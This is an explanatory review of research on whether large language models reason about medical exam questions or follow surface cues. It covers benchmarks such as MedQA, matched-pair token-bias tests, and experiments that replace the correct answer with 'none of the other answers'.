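# Do large language models reason about medicine or follow surface cues? What the tests show

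## What a correct answer on a medical exam can mean

A large language model (LLM) is a computer system that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. In 2022 LLMs reached the pass mark on questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), which doctors take to practise in the US, and by 2026 the best of them answered about 95% of such questions correctly. Researchers disagree about what these scores show. A model might get a question right by working out what is wrong with the patient, by using cues in the wording of the question and its options, or because the question and its answer were in the text it learned from.

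### One question, three routes

The following question, slightly shortened, comes from a collection of medical board exam questions introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020).

A 27-year-old man has had pain on urinating for three days. He uses condoms with his girlfriend, but he recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancún. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. He has no sores or rash. His urine contains white blood cells and tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme from those cells, but a culture is negative. What is the most likely cause?

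- A. *Chlamydia trachomatis*
- B. Systemic lupus erythematosus
- C. *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*
- D. *Treponema pallidum*

Exam writers call the question text the stem, the correct option the key and the wrong options distractors. The key here is A.

A doctor could reach the diagnosis of chlamydia from the findings. White cells in the urine point to inflammation in the urinary tract. The usual bacteria would normally have grown in the culture, but nothing did. Chlamydia does not grow in a routine urine culture, and it spreads through unprotected sex. *Treponema pallidum* causes syphilis, which more typically begins with a painless sore, and lupus would be an unlikely explanation for three days of burning. Jin and colleagues quote a textbook passage that supports the exam's answer: at least a third of men with a chlamydial infection of the urethra have no evident signs, but their urine generally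 contains white cells and leukocyte esterase.

A reader could also choose A with much less thought, by word association alone and without using the culture result. Many textbooks and web pages mention unprotected sex and painful urination near the word "chlamydia", and none of the other options is as strongly tied to those two phrases. Some cues are cruder still, such as the length of the options. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) measured how well such cues would score on the January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in Spain. Always picking the longest option would have earned 34.6%, compared with 25% for blind guessing among four options. The best model tested scored 94.8%. Crude cues therefore explain very little of that score, and if models do rely on cues, the cues must be subtler,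 such as associations between words.

Finally, a model may simply remember the question. Jin and colleagues took their questions from real and mock exams that anyone could read online, so a model trained on web pages may have already seen this case and its answer. When training text includes test questions, researchers call it contamination. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) point out in *From Small to Large* that the three routes earn the same mark but imply very different clinical ability.

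### How a model produces its answer

LLMs read and write text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, or single characters such as the "A" in front of an answer option. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. In the simplest exam tests, the model's whole answer is one token, the letter of an option.

The model can also write out some steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives a letter. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then fed everything back with a request for the letter. This made almost no difference for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, which scored 46.0% on USMLE questions when it answered directly and 46.1% on average over five versions of the step-by-step instruction.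 Codex, another OpenAI model, scored 60.2%, just over the pass mark of 60%, when the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt, had it write 100 chains of thought for every question and took the most common answer.

Newer models don't need this instruction. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical LLMs, describes large reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 series, as a subclass that developers train to write a long chain of thought before the final answer. The name "reasoning model" refers to that training, so a model can have the name whether or not it infers anything.

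### The question sets and the scores

Most experiments on this subject use the same few question sets, and the accompanying human scores need some care to interpret.

The question about the man with painful urination comes from MedQA. The English part of MedQA has 12,723 USMLE-style questions with four options each, and 1,273 of them form the test set. The usual "expert" score for MedQA, 87%, appears to come from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which gives about 87% as the 95th-percentile score among people taking the real exam. It is therefore the score of a very good exam candidate on a different set of questions.

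*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is far larger, with some 193,000 questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from practice tests for them. The questions average about 13 words, and many test a single fact. The expert score of 90% is the average mark of "merit candidates" in those exams, again not of practising physicians.

*PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and Liu, 2019) instead tests the reading of research. Its questions come from the titles of medical papers, such as whether statins before a coronary bypass reduce atrial fibrillation. The model gets the abstract without its conclusion and answers yes, no or maybe. The human score of 78% comes from one person.

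The other two sets come from *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024). MedBullets has 308 practice questions for the later, more clinical steps of the USMLE, all posted online since April 2022. JAMA Clinical Challenge has 1,524 real cases from the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, whose editors chose them because they were difficult or unusual.

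Nananukul and Kejriwal ran fourteen models on four of the five sets in September 2026:

| Question set | Human "expert" score | Best of the fourteen models |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 87% | 94.7% |
| MedMCQA | 90% | 83.8% |
| PubMedQA | 78% | 81.6% |
| MedBullets | none published | 89.1% |

Their fourteen models included no Claude or Gemini model, and other models have scored higher on MedQA. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026), a public leaderboard, ranked OpenAI's o1 first in April, at 96.5%. Vals AI has stopped running new models on it because scores had saturated. In September, Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* that OpenEvidence's Darwin model had scored 100%.

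Errors in the answer keys become a problem when scores are nearly perfect. All twelve models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's main comparison missed the same 107 questions across the four sets. The researchers had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the keys, and it classified 65 of the 107 as wrong, outdated or ambiguous. If OpenEvidence graded Darwin against the published MedQA keys, a perfect score would require matching any wrong answers in them. Faulty items may also explain part of the shortfall on MedMCQA, where some options contain typing errors that change their meaning and all twelve models missed 48 of 1,000 questions. They are unlikely to explain all of it, since the gap to the human figure is 6.2 points and the human candidates presumably lost marks to bad questions too.

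### A definition of inference that a test can check

*Critique of impure reason* distinguishes a model's conclusion, the reasoning outcome, from the flow of logic that leads to it, the reasoning behaviour. An exam score measures only outcomes. To study the logic without looking inside the model, an experimenter has to compare its answers across different versions of a question. A useful working definition for this purpose is that a model infers an answer if the facts of the case and medical knowledge support it, so that the answer changes when, and only when, those facts change.

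The diagnosis for the man with painful urination should stay the same if his mother has high blood pressure instead of rheumatoid arthritis, if his holiday was in Lisbon instead of Cancún, or if chlamydia is printed as option C. But the answer should change to *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* if the urine results stay the same and his symptoms have lasted four months instead of three days, the case no longer mentions unprotected sex, and he has night sweats, weight loss and a brother with tuberculosis. This is because white cells in the urine with a negative routine culture are also a classic sign of tuberculosis of the urinary tract.

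A model that had memorised "chlamydia" for this patient would still answer correctly with the new holiday and the new mother, but would get the tuberculosis version wrong. A model that relied on the option letter would fail as soon as chlamydia moved to C. Researchers call it token bias when a model's answers shift predictably with changes in wording that leave the logic the same. Testing only with irrelevant changes would be a mistake, because a model that ignores the patient can look perfectly stable.

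A wrong answer on an altered question can still have more than one cause. Nananukul and Kejriwal show two models from the developer Qwen answering the same question with fluent, confident explanations of about the same length and form. The models disagreed on one anatomical fact, which decided the answer. The model that got it wrong seems to have reasoned correctly from a false premise, which is a failure of knowledge. A test of inference therefore also needs to check that the model knows the relevant medicine.

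### Doctors recognise patterns too

Dual-process accounts of clinical reasoning, which medical educators took from cognitive psychology, describe two ways of reaching a diagnosis. One is fast and intuitive, as when a doctor sees a band of painful blisters on one side of the chest and immediately thinks of shingles. The other is slow and analytic, as when the same doctor works through a patient's drugs, fluid balance and urine tests to find out why the blood sodium is low. Experienced doctors use both, often on the same patient, first recognizing a possible diagnosis and then checking it analytically.

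*Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?* (Merenda, Gómez-Pérez and Rigau, 2026) divides reasoning differently, into abduction (forming a hypothesis that would explain the findings), deduction (working out what else should be true if the hypothesis holds) and induction (drawing a general rule from observations). Recognition can supply the hypothesis here too, but the hypothesis still needs checking.

The check fails in one of their examples. A 22-year-old man has trouble breathing and a swollen tongue and lips after a football hit him in the face. Swelling of this kind suggests a severe allergic reaction, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B chose the standard treatment for that, epinephrine, as a hurried doctor might. But the man has had similar episodes before, this one followed a minor injury, and he has no rash and normal blood pressure. Those details suggest hereditary angioedema, a shortage of a protein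 that limits swelling, so the correct answer is fresh frozen plasma, which replaces the protein. The model's explanation mentioned plasma as a treatment for the hereditary form but rejected it as not first-line in an emergency.

Calling a model a pattern matcher therefore does little to settle whether it reasons. The doctor who recognises shingles is also matching a pattern, but she passes the test of inference because her pattern consists of clinical findings, and she would not make the diagnosis without the blisters. Relying on other patterns, such as an option's position or a stock phrase in the stem, would count against a model. A model may well use both kinds, even within one question.

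### Two readings of a high score

Some researchers read the scores as a sign of emerging reasoning. The questions often require a model to combine several findings with knowledge that isn't given in the question, and it is hard to see how loose word associations would get 95% of them right. Liévin and colleagues found some direct evidence for this view early on, when a medical expert on their team read 50 of InstructGPT's chains of thought and found at least one correct reasoning step in 70% of them and correct recall of medical knowledge in 72%. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal et al., 2023) presented the 86.5% score of Google's Med-PaLM 2 on MedQA as part of rapid progress towards physician-level performance. It also reported that physicians compared written answers to 1,066 consumer health questions and preferred the model's answers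 to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria.

The expert's reading is weaker evidence than it may sound, because one person did it and a single sound step anywhere in the text was enough to count. 62% of the chains contained wrong steps. A chain can also end with the correct answer even though its reasoning doesn't support that answer. For example, InstructGPT was asked which factor most strongly indicated a poor outlook for a nine-year-old boy with leukaemia. It went through his age, chromosomal abnormality, fever and first symptoms, wrote that all of them indicated a poor prognosis, and then chose the chromosomal abnormality, which is correct. Under two other versions of the step-by-step instruction, it chose his age.

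Other researchers see mostly surface association. Chen and colleagues argue that board exams rely on textbook knowledge, which suits LLMs because they learn medicine mainly from medical texts, whereas doctors need help with patients who don't match the textbook. In their tests, GPT-4 scored 78.6% on four-option MedQA questions, but 66.2% on the newer MedBullets questions and 67.3% on the JAMA cases. The gap between MedQA and MedBullets has since narrowed. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the two best models on MedQA in Nananukul and Kejriwal's comparison, scored 5.6 points lower on MedBullets than on MedQA, compared with 12.4 points lower for GPT-4.

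Merenda and colleagues tested 77 models to find out whether their abilities reflect "genuine reasoning or sophisticated pattern matching". Even the strongest, including OpenAI's o3, had difficulty scoring above 50%. Low scores were to be expected, because most of the questions came from a collection whose makers had kept only those that fewer than half of the systems they tried could answer. The models are also no longer the best available. The result shows that some questions were still hard for models of that generation, but it is weaker evidence of how they got easier ones right.

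García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón compared which questions on the Spanish exams were hard for people and which were hard for models. Their simulation suggested that the two difficulty rankings would correlate at about 0.63 if the models were better than people by the same margin throughout. The actual correlation was 0.40. Evidently, somewhat different questions are hard for models and for people, which is a reason not to interpret a model's score of 95% the way we would interpret a doctor's. This does not show that the models rely on surface cues, because a model that was trained on far more medical text than any candidate has read, and that reasoned well from it, might also struggle with different questions than people do.

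## Token bias as a hypothesis that can be tested

Researchers can directly test whether wording drives a model's answers by rewording a question without changing its logic and seeing whether the model does worse. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a statistical test in *A Peek into Token Bias*. They used short puzzles in logic and probability, where it is much easier than in medicine to tell when two questions have the same logic.

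Under the formal definition, a model has token bias only if the direction in which its output will shift can be predicted from the altered wording. A model whose answers change at random when the wording changes is unreliable, but it does not have token bias in this sense.

### The invariance principle

The definition rests on the principle of invariance from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which says that a rational person's preferences should not change when the same decision is framed differently. Jiang and colleagues apply this principle to reasoning more broadly, so that a genuine reasoner should reach the same conclusion when only trivial content changes.

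In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known puzzle, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Is it more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement? About 80% of people choose the second option, according to a figure quoted in *chatgpt challenges the case for human irrationality*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. But the second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

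Jiang and colleagues wrote many problems of this kind and faulty syllogisms such as "All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly." The conclusion doesn't follow, because the flowers that fade quickly may not include any roses. They also took a puzzle from mathematics about finding the fastest three of 25 horses in as few races as possible, with five horses to a race and no stopwatch.

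### How the researchers altered the problems

For most of the puzzles, the researchers used GPT-4 to help write new text from lists of occupations, stories, symptoms and celebrities, so that the models could not have memorised the exact problem. They then made an altered copy of each puzzle. They changed horses to bunnies and, in some versions, 25 animals to 36. They replaced Taylor Swift with Lauren in a question about her next tour, "all roses" with "roses", and "some" with "a subset of". In the Linda experiment, the prompt included a solved example before the question, and the researchers replaced the example about Linda with one about a man called Bob.

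They also replaced the tempting detail in some conjunction problems. In one, Kai, a community leader passionate about his heritage, joined cultural preservation groups in the original and learned the ukulele in the altered copy. They added references to Bloomberg and MIT to some syllogisms, and added hints to some problems, such as a warning that this was a "Linda Problem".

Some of these changes are larger than they sound. Bob's example differs from Linda's in more than the name. He studied environmental science and rides a bicycle, and the options are that he works for a renewable energy company, or that he works for one and also belongs to an environmental group. The correct option comes first in Linda's example and second in Bob's. In four of the five kinds of question that followed, as the paper describes them, the correct option came first. Unless the researchers shuffled the options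 afterwards, a model that copied the position of the example's answer would do well after Linda's example and badly after Bob's, whatever the names were.

"A subset of" is also a problem because a subset in mathematics can be empty, so on a very strict reading "a subset of roses fade quickly" is always true. Few people would read it that way, but the example shows how hard it is to keep the logic fixed even in a three-line syllogism.

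### Counting matched pairs

An original problem and its altered copy form a matched pair, and the same model answers both. Suppose that a model answers 100 pairs with these results:

| | Altered version right | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original right** | n11 = 62 | n12 = 18 |
| **Original wrong** | n21 = 4 | n22 = 16 |

The test uses only the 22 pairs with a split result. n12 counts the pairs in which the model got the original right and the altered version wrong, and n21 counts the reverse. Under the null hypothesis, the two kinds of split are equally likely. A model that reasons may still make occasional mistakes, but they should be equally likely on either version.

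If so, each split pair is like the toss of a fair coin, and n21 follows a binomial distribution with 22 tosses and a probability of one half. The chance of getting four or fewer is about 0.002, so the exact test rejects the null hypothesis. With more than ten split pairs, a normal approximation also works:

z = (n21 − n12) / √(n21 + n12) = (4 − 18) / √22 ≈ −2.98

This is the McNemar statistic, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. A negative value means the model did worse on the altered version. If a researcher predicted a drop in advance, a value below about −1.64 is significant at the usual 5% level. Jiang and colleagues predicted a direction for most of their alterations and adjusted the results for the large number of tests.

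The model's accuracy in this example falls from 80% to 66%, a drop of 14 percentage points. The same counts of 18 and 4 among 1,000 pairs would give the same z but a drop of only 1.4 points. Researchers therefore have to report the size of the drop along with z, because z alone can make a trivial effect look serious.

### What the models of 2024 did

Jiang and colleagues tested nine models: three from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o), three Llama models from Meta, two Claude 3 models from Anthropic, and Mistral Large. They prompted them in up to six ways, with or without step-by-step instructions and with no, one or three solved examples. Their full results give these totals for the main alterations:

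| Alteration | Pairs | Predicted effect on accuracy | Tests that rejected the null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting detail replaced by an unrelated one | 400 | Rise | 51 of 54 |
| Linda example replaced by Bob example | 500 | Fall | 16 of 18 |
| Celebrity replaced by a generic name | 100 | Rise | 19 of 54 |
| "All" and "some" reworded | 200 | Fall | 23 of 54 |
| Respected institutions added | 200 | Either | 36 of 54 |
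| Hints added | 800 | Rise | 36 of 36 |

The tempting details had a large effect. When GPT-4o answered directly, it got the tempting version wrong and the unrelated version right in 360 pairs, and did the reverse in only 5. It therefore solved at most a tenth of the tempting problems.

The evidence on names and quantifiers is weaker than the paper's text suggests. Jiang and colleagues write that they rejected all the null hypotheses about celebrity names, but their results list 19 rejections in 54 tests. With 100 pairs, though, the tests may have missed some small effects. Adding the names of famous institutions had no consistent effect. The models did better in 20 of the 36 significant tests and worse in 16.

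The hint results are the hardest to interpret. Every model did better with hints, but so do most students, so improvement alone doesn't show that a model can't reason. The stronger hint also gave away the answer by telling the model to choose the option with a single event.

### What newer models do

Newer models often still do better on problems with famous wording. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested 16 configurations of recent models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, on classic probability paradoxes and disguised versions of them. The models solved almost all the classics, apart from Simpson's paradox, but their performance fell by more than 20% on average on the disguised versions. The models that answered without a chain of thought did worst. The drop may understate the effect of familiarity, since some of the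 stronger models identified the original problem behind the disguised version. But disguised problems can also be longer and harder to follow, which would lower scores regardless of familiarity.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in Jev, a model that returns a choice with probabilities instead of text. Jev solved a Linda-type problem in all 500 runs and got an edited version wrong in all 500, with about 95% confidence. One edited problem could be a fluke, so the researchers wrote 30 more. On these, Jev was wrong in 54% of runs, but it was always right on eleven and always wrong on nine.

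Changing only the names now seems to matter little for most models. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might", mostly with thinking turned off. They compared names from seven nationality groups with the letters X and Y. For 23 models, the largest difference was at most 4.7 points.

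Some models also reason consistently when the content changes. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) compared syllogisms in which logic and common sense agree with ones in which they conflict. Accuracy differed by under 2 points for the best of the 14 models and by 46.9 points for the worst. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned about causes in nearly the same way under eight combinations of content and prompt.

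Thinking for longer does not fully solve the problem, however. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), typing errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by an average of 14.7 points with thinking on, a larger drop than with thinking off.

### From "biased" to "not reasoning"

Jiang and colleagues apply a strict standard for genuine reasoning and conclude that LLMs do not yet meet it. When the prompt included three solved examples, GPT-4o answered nearly all the conjunction problems correctly, and the test did not reject the null hypothesis about tempting details. They argue that rejecting it under other prompts is enough to support their conclusion.

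By that standard, most people are not genuine reasoners either. Someone who gets the Linda problem wrong can usually see at once that there can't be more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Some psychologists doubt that the usual answer is a mistake in reasoning, because people may take "probable" to mean "plausible". A fall in accuracy shows that wording affects a model's answers, but not that it is the only thing that does. In the example with 100 pairs, the model solved 62 problems in both versions, and McNemar's test leaves those pairs out.

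In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) found a good way to tell distraction from inability, which was to make famous puzzles trivial with tiny edits. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and the proof takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they obviously can, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

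Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% of the famous puzzles but only 62.9% of the easy versions, and OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%. The researchers then changed the setting of 64 of the easy versions, for example by replacing chameleons with football fans. On those 64, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 55% to 66% and o3 from 75% to 80%, and every other model tested also improved. The models could do some of the reasoning they had seemed unable to do, and had made mistakes because the easy versions resembled famous puzzles.

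There is some evidence of the same mixture inside the models. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) summarises work by Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2025), who traced a circuit that carries out syllogistic inference in three stages. Other components, which encode common beliefs, can contaminate its result. A model like this has both a mechanism for inference and a bias, so the question of whether it reasons or follows cues has no single answer.

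### What a pass is worth

A model can also pass the test without reasoning. Llama 2 70B, answering directly, had no split pairs in the experiment with reworded quantifiers. All 200 syllogisms came from the same faulty template, so the correct answer was always no. A model that gave the same answer to everything would also have no split pairs and appear perfectly invariant.

The conjunction problems have a similar weakness. The correct option is always the shorter one, because the other option repeats it and adds a detail. GPT-4o may have learned the rule of probability from its three solved examples, or it may have learned to pick the shorter option.

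Hasan and colleagues guard against models that always give the same answer by mixing questions whose answer is yes with ones whose answer is no, and scoring each model on the kind it does worse on. Only nine of their 29 models scored above 50% on this measure. One small model, Qwen3 0.6B, had an overall accuracy of 54.8% although it said yes to nearly everything.

Changes in both directions can also cancel out. When Jiang and colleagues added respected institutions to the syllogisms, Claude 3 Opus, answering directly, went from right to wrong on 19 pairs and from wrong to right on 28. The difference was not significant, so the test did not reject the null hypothesis, although almost a quarter of the 200 results had changed. Some of those changes may be chance variation between runs. Still, a model that infers its answers should give the same answer to both versions, which is a stricter requirement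 than making equal numbers of mistakes on each.

### What medicine adds

Jiang and colleagues included some medical problems, modelled on a question from Tversky and Kahneman about a 55-year-old woman with a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The task is to judge whether she is more likely to have weakness on one side of her body, or both that weakness and shortness of breath. As in the Linda problem, the first option is correct because two symptoms together can't be more likely than either one. The second is tempting because shortness of breath is typical of an embolism and one-sided weakness is not, but a model could answer such questions correctly without knowing what an embolism is.

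Diagnosis is different because almost any detail can be evidence. Changing Linda to Bob makes no difference in a problem about a bank teller, but in a patient with sudden lower abdominal pain, it rules out an ectopic pregnancy. Changing horses to bunnies can matter too. If a farm worker has a fever, a skin ulcer and swollen lymph nodes, contact with rabbits would point to tularaemia, an infection people often catch from them. Even a near-synonym can change the case, since "crushing" chest pain suggests a heart attack more strongly than "burning" chest pain.

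Someone with clinical knowledge therefore has to check every pair before it is used to test a model. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes a simple version of this check for school mathematics. Its 677 pairs differ only in names or number formats, such as "5 dollars" for "$5", and the researchers discarded every pair in which the change made the problem ambiguous. For medical questions, doctors could answer both versions without knowing which was the original.

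The null hypothesis of equal accuracy only makes sense if the two versions of a question are about equally hard, so agreeing that the key is still correct is not enough. If the man with painful urination had not had unprotected sex, chlamydia might still be the best of the four options, but the case for it would be weaker, and even a good reasoner would get such questions wrong more often. Doctors' scores on both versions would be a useful check.

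The phrasing of the question needs the same care. Hasan and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 78.5% on questions that began "Is it incorrect" or "Is it invalid", and 17.5% when they began "Is it not correct" or "Is it not valid". Formally, all four openings ask the same thing, but in ordinary speech "Is it not correct that...?" often invites the listener to agree. Phrasing also carries conventional meanings in medical exams. The "next step" for a patient with a suspected embolism may be a scan, while the "best treatment" is a drug that prevents clotting, so swapping the phrases would change the correct answer.

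A medical version of the test also needs pairs in which the answer should change, like the tuberculosis version of the man's case. Avena and colleagues included one such problem, based on the Monty Hall game show puzzle. In the original puzzle, a contestant who wants the car should switch doors after the host opens one. In their version, the contestant wants a particular sheep instead and should stay with the first door. Several models still recommended switching, as in the original.

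## Replacing the correct answer with "none of the other answers"

The best-known test in medicine of whether a model depends on familiar wording keeps the patient's case the same but replaces the correct answer with "None of the other answers" (NOTA). To get the question right, a model has to reject every other option. Most models do much worse on these questions. They may rely on familiar answers, or they may avoid options that reject all the others or pick whichever option is least wrong. The altered questions may also be harder for anyone.

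### An experiment with 68 exam questions

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 questions from MedQA and replaced the correct answer in each with "none of the other answers" (NOTA). A clinician confirmed that NOTA was the correct choice in 68 of them. In the paper's example, about a newborn's foot, the original answer was "Reassurance". Some foot deformities in newborns, such as a flexible inward curve of the front of the foot, usually straighten without treatment. A model that classifies the deformity as harmless should choose "Reassurance" when it is listed and NOTA when it is not.

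Six models answered both versions of the 68 questions, with an instruction to reason step by step:

| Model | Original questions | With NOTA as the key | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.2% | 61.8% | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92.6% | 58.8% | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 48.5% | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

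DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the only two reasoning models tested, lost the least accuracy. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should score about the same on both versions, because the replacement doesn't change the clinical reasoning. They interpret the drops in accuracy as a sign of pattern matching and recommend that, for now, such models be used only to support clinicians, with human oversight.

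### How much 68 questions can show

Press accounts of the experiment give conflicting numbers, partly because the paper's table and text disagree. The table contains the falls listed above, but the text gives 33.8 points for Claude, 36.8 for Gemini and 26.5 for GPT-4o. The text also describes DeepSeek-R1's net loss of six questions as six questions "incorrect". Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers* used the text's figures, reporting that DeepSeek got six of the 68 questions wrong and ChatGPT 18. According to the table, DeepSeek-R1 got 11 wrong and GPT-4o 35. Dolan's (2025) headline, *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, fits Llama 3.3 much better than DeepSeek-R1, which still answered 57 of the 68 questions correctly.

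The net loss also isn't enough to tell whether a fall is significant, because McNemar's test depends on how many questions a model lost and how many it gained, and the paper reports neither. If DeepSeek-R1 lost six questions and gained none, the exact test gives p = 0.03. If it lost seven and gained one, p = 0.07, and if it lost eight and gained two, p = 0.11. Bedi and colleagues report a significant fall for every model, but under the exact test, DeepSeek-R1's fall would be significant only if it gained no questions.

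The evidence for the other falls is much stronger. o3-mini got only three of the original questions wrong, so it can't have gained more than three. Even then it would have lost 14, which gives p = 0.01. The remaining four models had net losses of at least 18 questions, which would be significant whatever the mix of gains and losses.

The sample is too small, though, to rank models whose accuracy fell by similar amounts. The paper's 95% confidence intervals are 2.7 to 18.9 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 10.8 to 29.7 for o3-mini, which overlap considerably. These intervals are only a rough guide, because their end points are all multiples of 1/74, not 1/68, which suggests that they came from a slightly different set of questions.

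### Why rejecting every option is harder

A reasoner might not score the same on both versions, because replacing the correct answer can make a question harder. In the original question about the man with painful urination, a candidate who recognises chlamydia can ignore the other three options. If NOTA replaces chlamydia, the candidate has to rule out tuberculosis, which can produce the same urine results. Three days of symptoms after unprotected sex make tuberculosis unlikely but don't exclude it. The question also asks for the *most likely* cause, which some candidates would take to mean the most likely of those listed.

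To estimate how much harder this makes the task, suppose that a model correctly rejects each wrong option with probability r, and that its judgements of different options are independent. It then rejects all k wrong options with probability r^k. A model that rejects one wrong option 90% of the time would reject three only about 73% of the time (0.9³ ≈ 0.73).

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, varied the number of distractors, so their results can serve as a check on this rule. They tested 17 models on questions from MedMCQA, MedQA and the JAMA cases, either with the key present or with "None of the Above" in its place. The newest model was GPT-5.2 Chat. The table shows its scores when it had to answer with a single token and no chain of thought, together with the scores that the rule predicts from its result with one distractor:

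| Question set | Key present, 3 distractors | NOTA, 1 distractor | NOTA, 2 distractors (rule) | NOTA, 3 distractors (rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 84.0% | 80.8% | 66.0% (65.3%) | 51.5% (52.8%) |
| MedQA | 92.2% | 92.0% | 79.8% (84.6%) | 74.0% (77.9%) |
| JAMA cases | 78.5% | 83.8% | 63.0% (70.2%) | 50.7% (58.8%) |

The rule fits MedMCQA almost perfectly. On MedQA and the JAMA cases, the model did somewhat worse than the rule predicts, but much of the drop still comes from having to reject three distractors instead of one. With a single distractor, replacing the correct answer lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by only 3.5 points on MedQA and 6.2 points on the JAMA cases. These single-distractor scores are somewhat inflated, since blind guessing between two options would score 50%. Still, anyone who judges the options one by one, including a doctor, would lose accuracy in the same way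 as the number of options grows.

Some questions are unsuitable for this replacement and make the fall in accuracy look larger than it should. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a question about what to call an unborn animal that already has the basic structure of its kind. The options are zygote, blastocyst, embryo and fetus, and the correct answer is fetus. If NOTA replaces "fetus", "embryo" becomes tempting because it is the stage just before. They point out a similar problem with questions about cannula size, where the next size up or down may seem good enough.

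The clinician who worked with Bedi and colleagues found only 68 of 100 altered MedQA questions suitable. Guo and colleagues used up to 1,200 questions from each set and describe no such check. If a similar share of their MedQA questions were unsuitable, that alone could explain most of GPT-5.2's errors there. An even larger share of the JAMA cases may be unsuitable because they ask "What would you do next?", and the second-best step for a patient is often defensible.

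A practising physician who reviewed samples from several question sets for *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found a flawed MedMCQA question that reads, in full, "Concentration of tropicamide". The options are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, without units. Tropicamide is a drug in eye drops, and the physician noted that its concentration could be anything. Replacing one of those numbers with NOTA would not test reasoning.

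### Choosing the least wrong option

Even when the questions are suitable, a model could fail because of how it chooses. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models compare the options and pick the best one without rejecting the others. This is enough to pass an ordinary exam, but it fails when every option except "none of the other answers" is wrong.

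For each model, the researchers first selected questions from MedMCQA and a general question set that it answered correctly in every possible order of the options. This made it unlikely that a correct answer came from luck or from the position of the correct option. They then turned each option into a separate true-or-false question. On the MedMCQA questions, GPT-4o accepted 88.7% of the correct options and rejected 80.2% of the wrong ones. Llama 3 70B accepted 92.3% of the correct options but rejected only 42.3% of the wrong ones, even though it had always picked the correct option when the options appeared together.

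They also replaced the correct answer with "None of the above" in the same questions. GPT-4o chose it 60.1% of the time and Llama 3 70B 24.9%. GPT-4o rejected single wrong options 80.2% of the time. If it rejected three independently at that rate, it would get about 52% of the questions right, so its difficulty with single options is more than enough to explain its score. The same calculation fits Llama 3 70B badly, predicting only 8%. That model probably accepted many wrong statements because it tends to answer yes, which would matter less when it has to choose from a list.

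Two further experiments support this account. In one, the researchers replaced the correct answer with a meaningless string and told the models that they could respond "no answer". GPT-4o did so for 60.0% of the MedMCQA questions, almost exactly the rate at which it chose NOTA, and picked a wrong option for most of the rest. In the other, the researchers let the models select more than one option on questions they had originally got wrong. GPT-4o included the correct option 83.2% of the time and its earlier wrong choice 92.1% of the time, so it evidently usually treated both as acceptable.

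A model that picks the least wrong option could be using sound clinical knowledge to rank the options, so its choice doesn't necessarily mean it is matching surface patterns. Exam candidates also learn to choose the best available answer, as questions about the "most likely diagnosis" or the "best next step" require.

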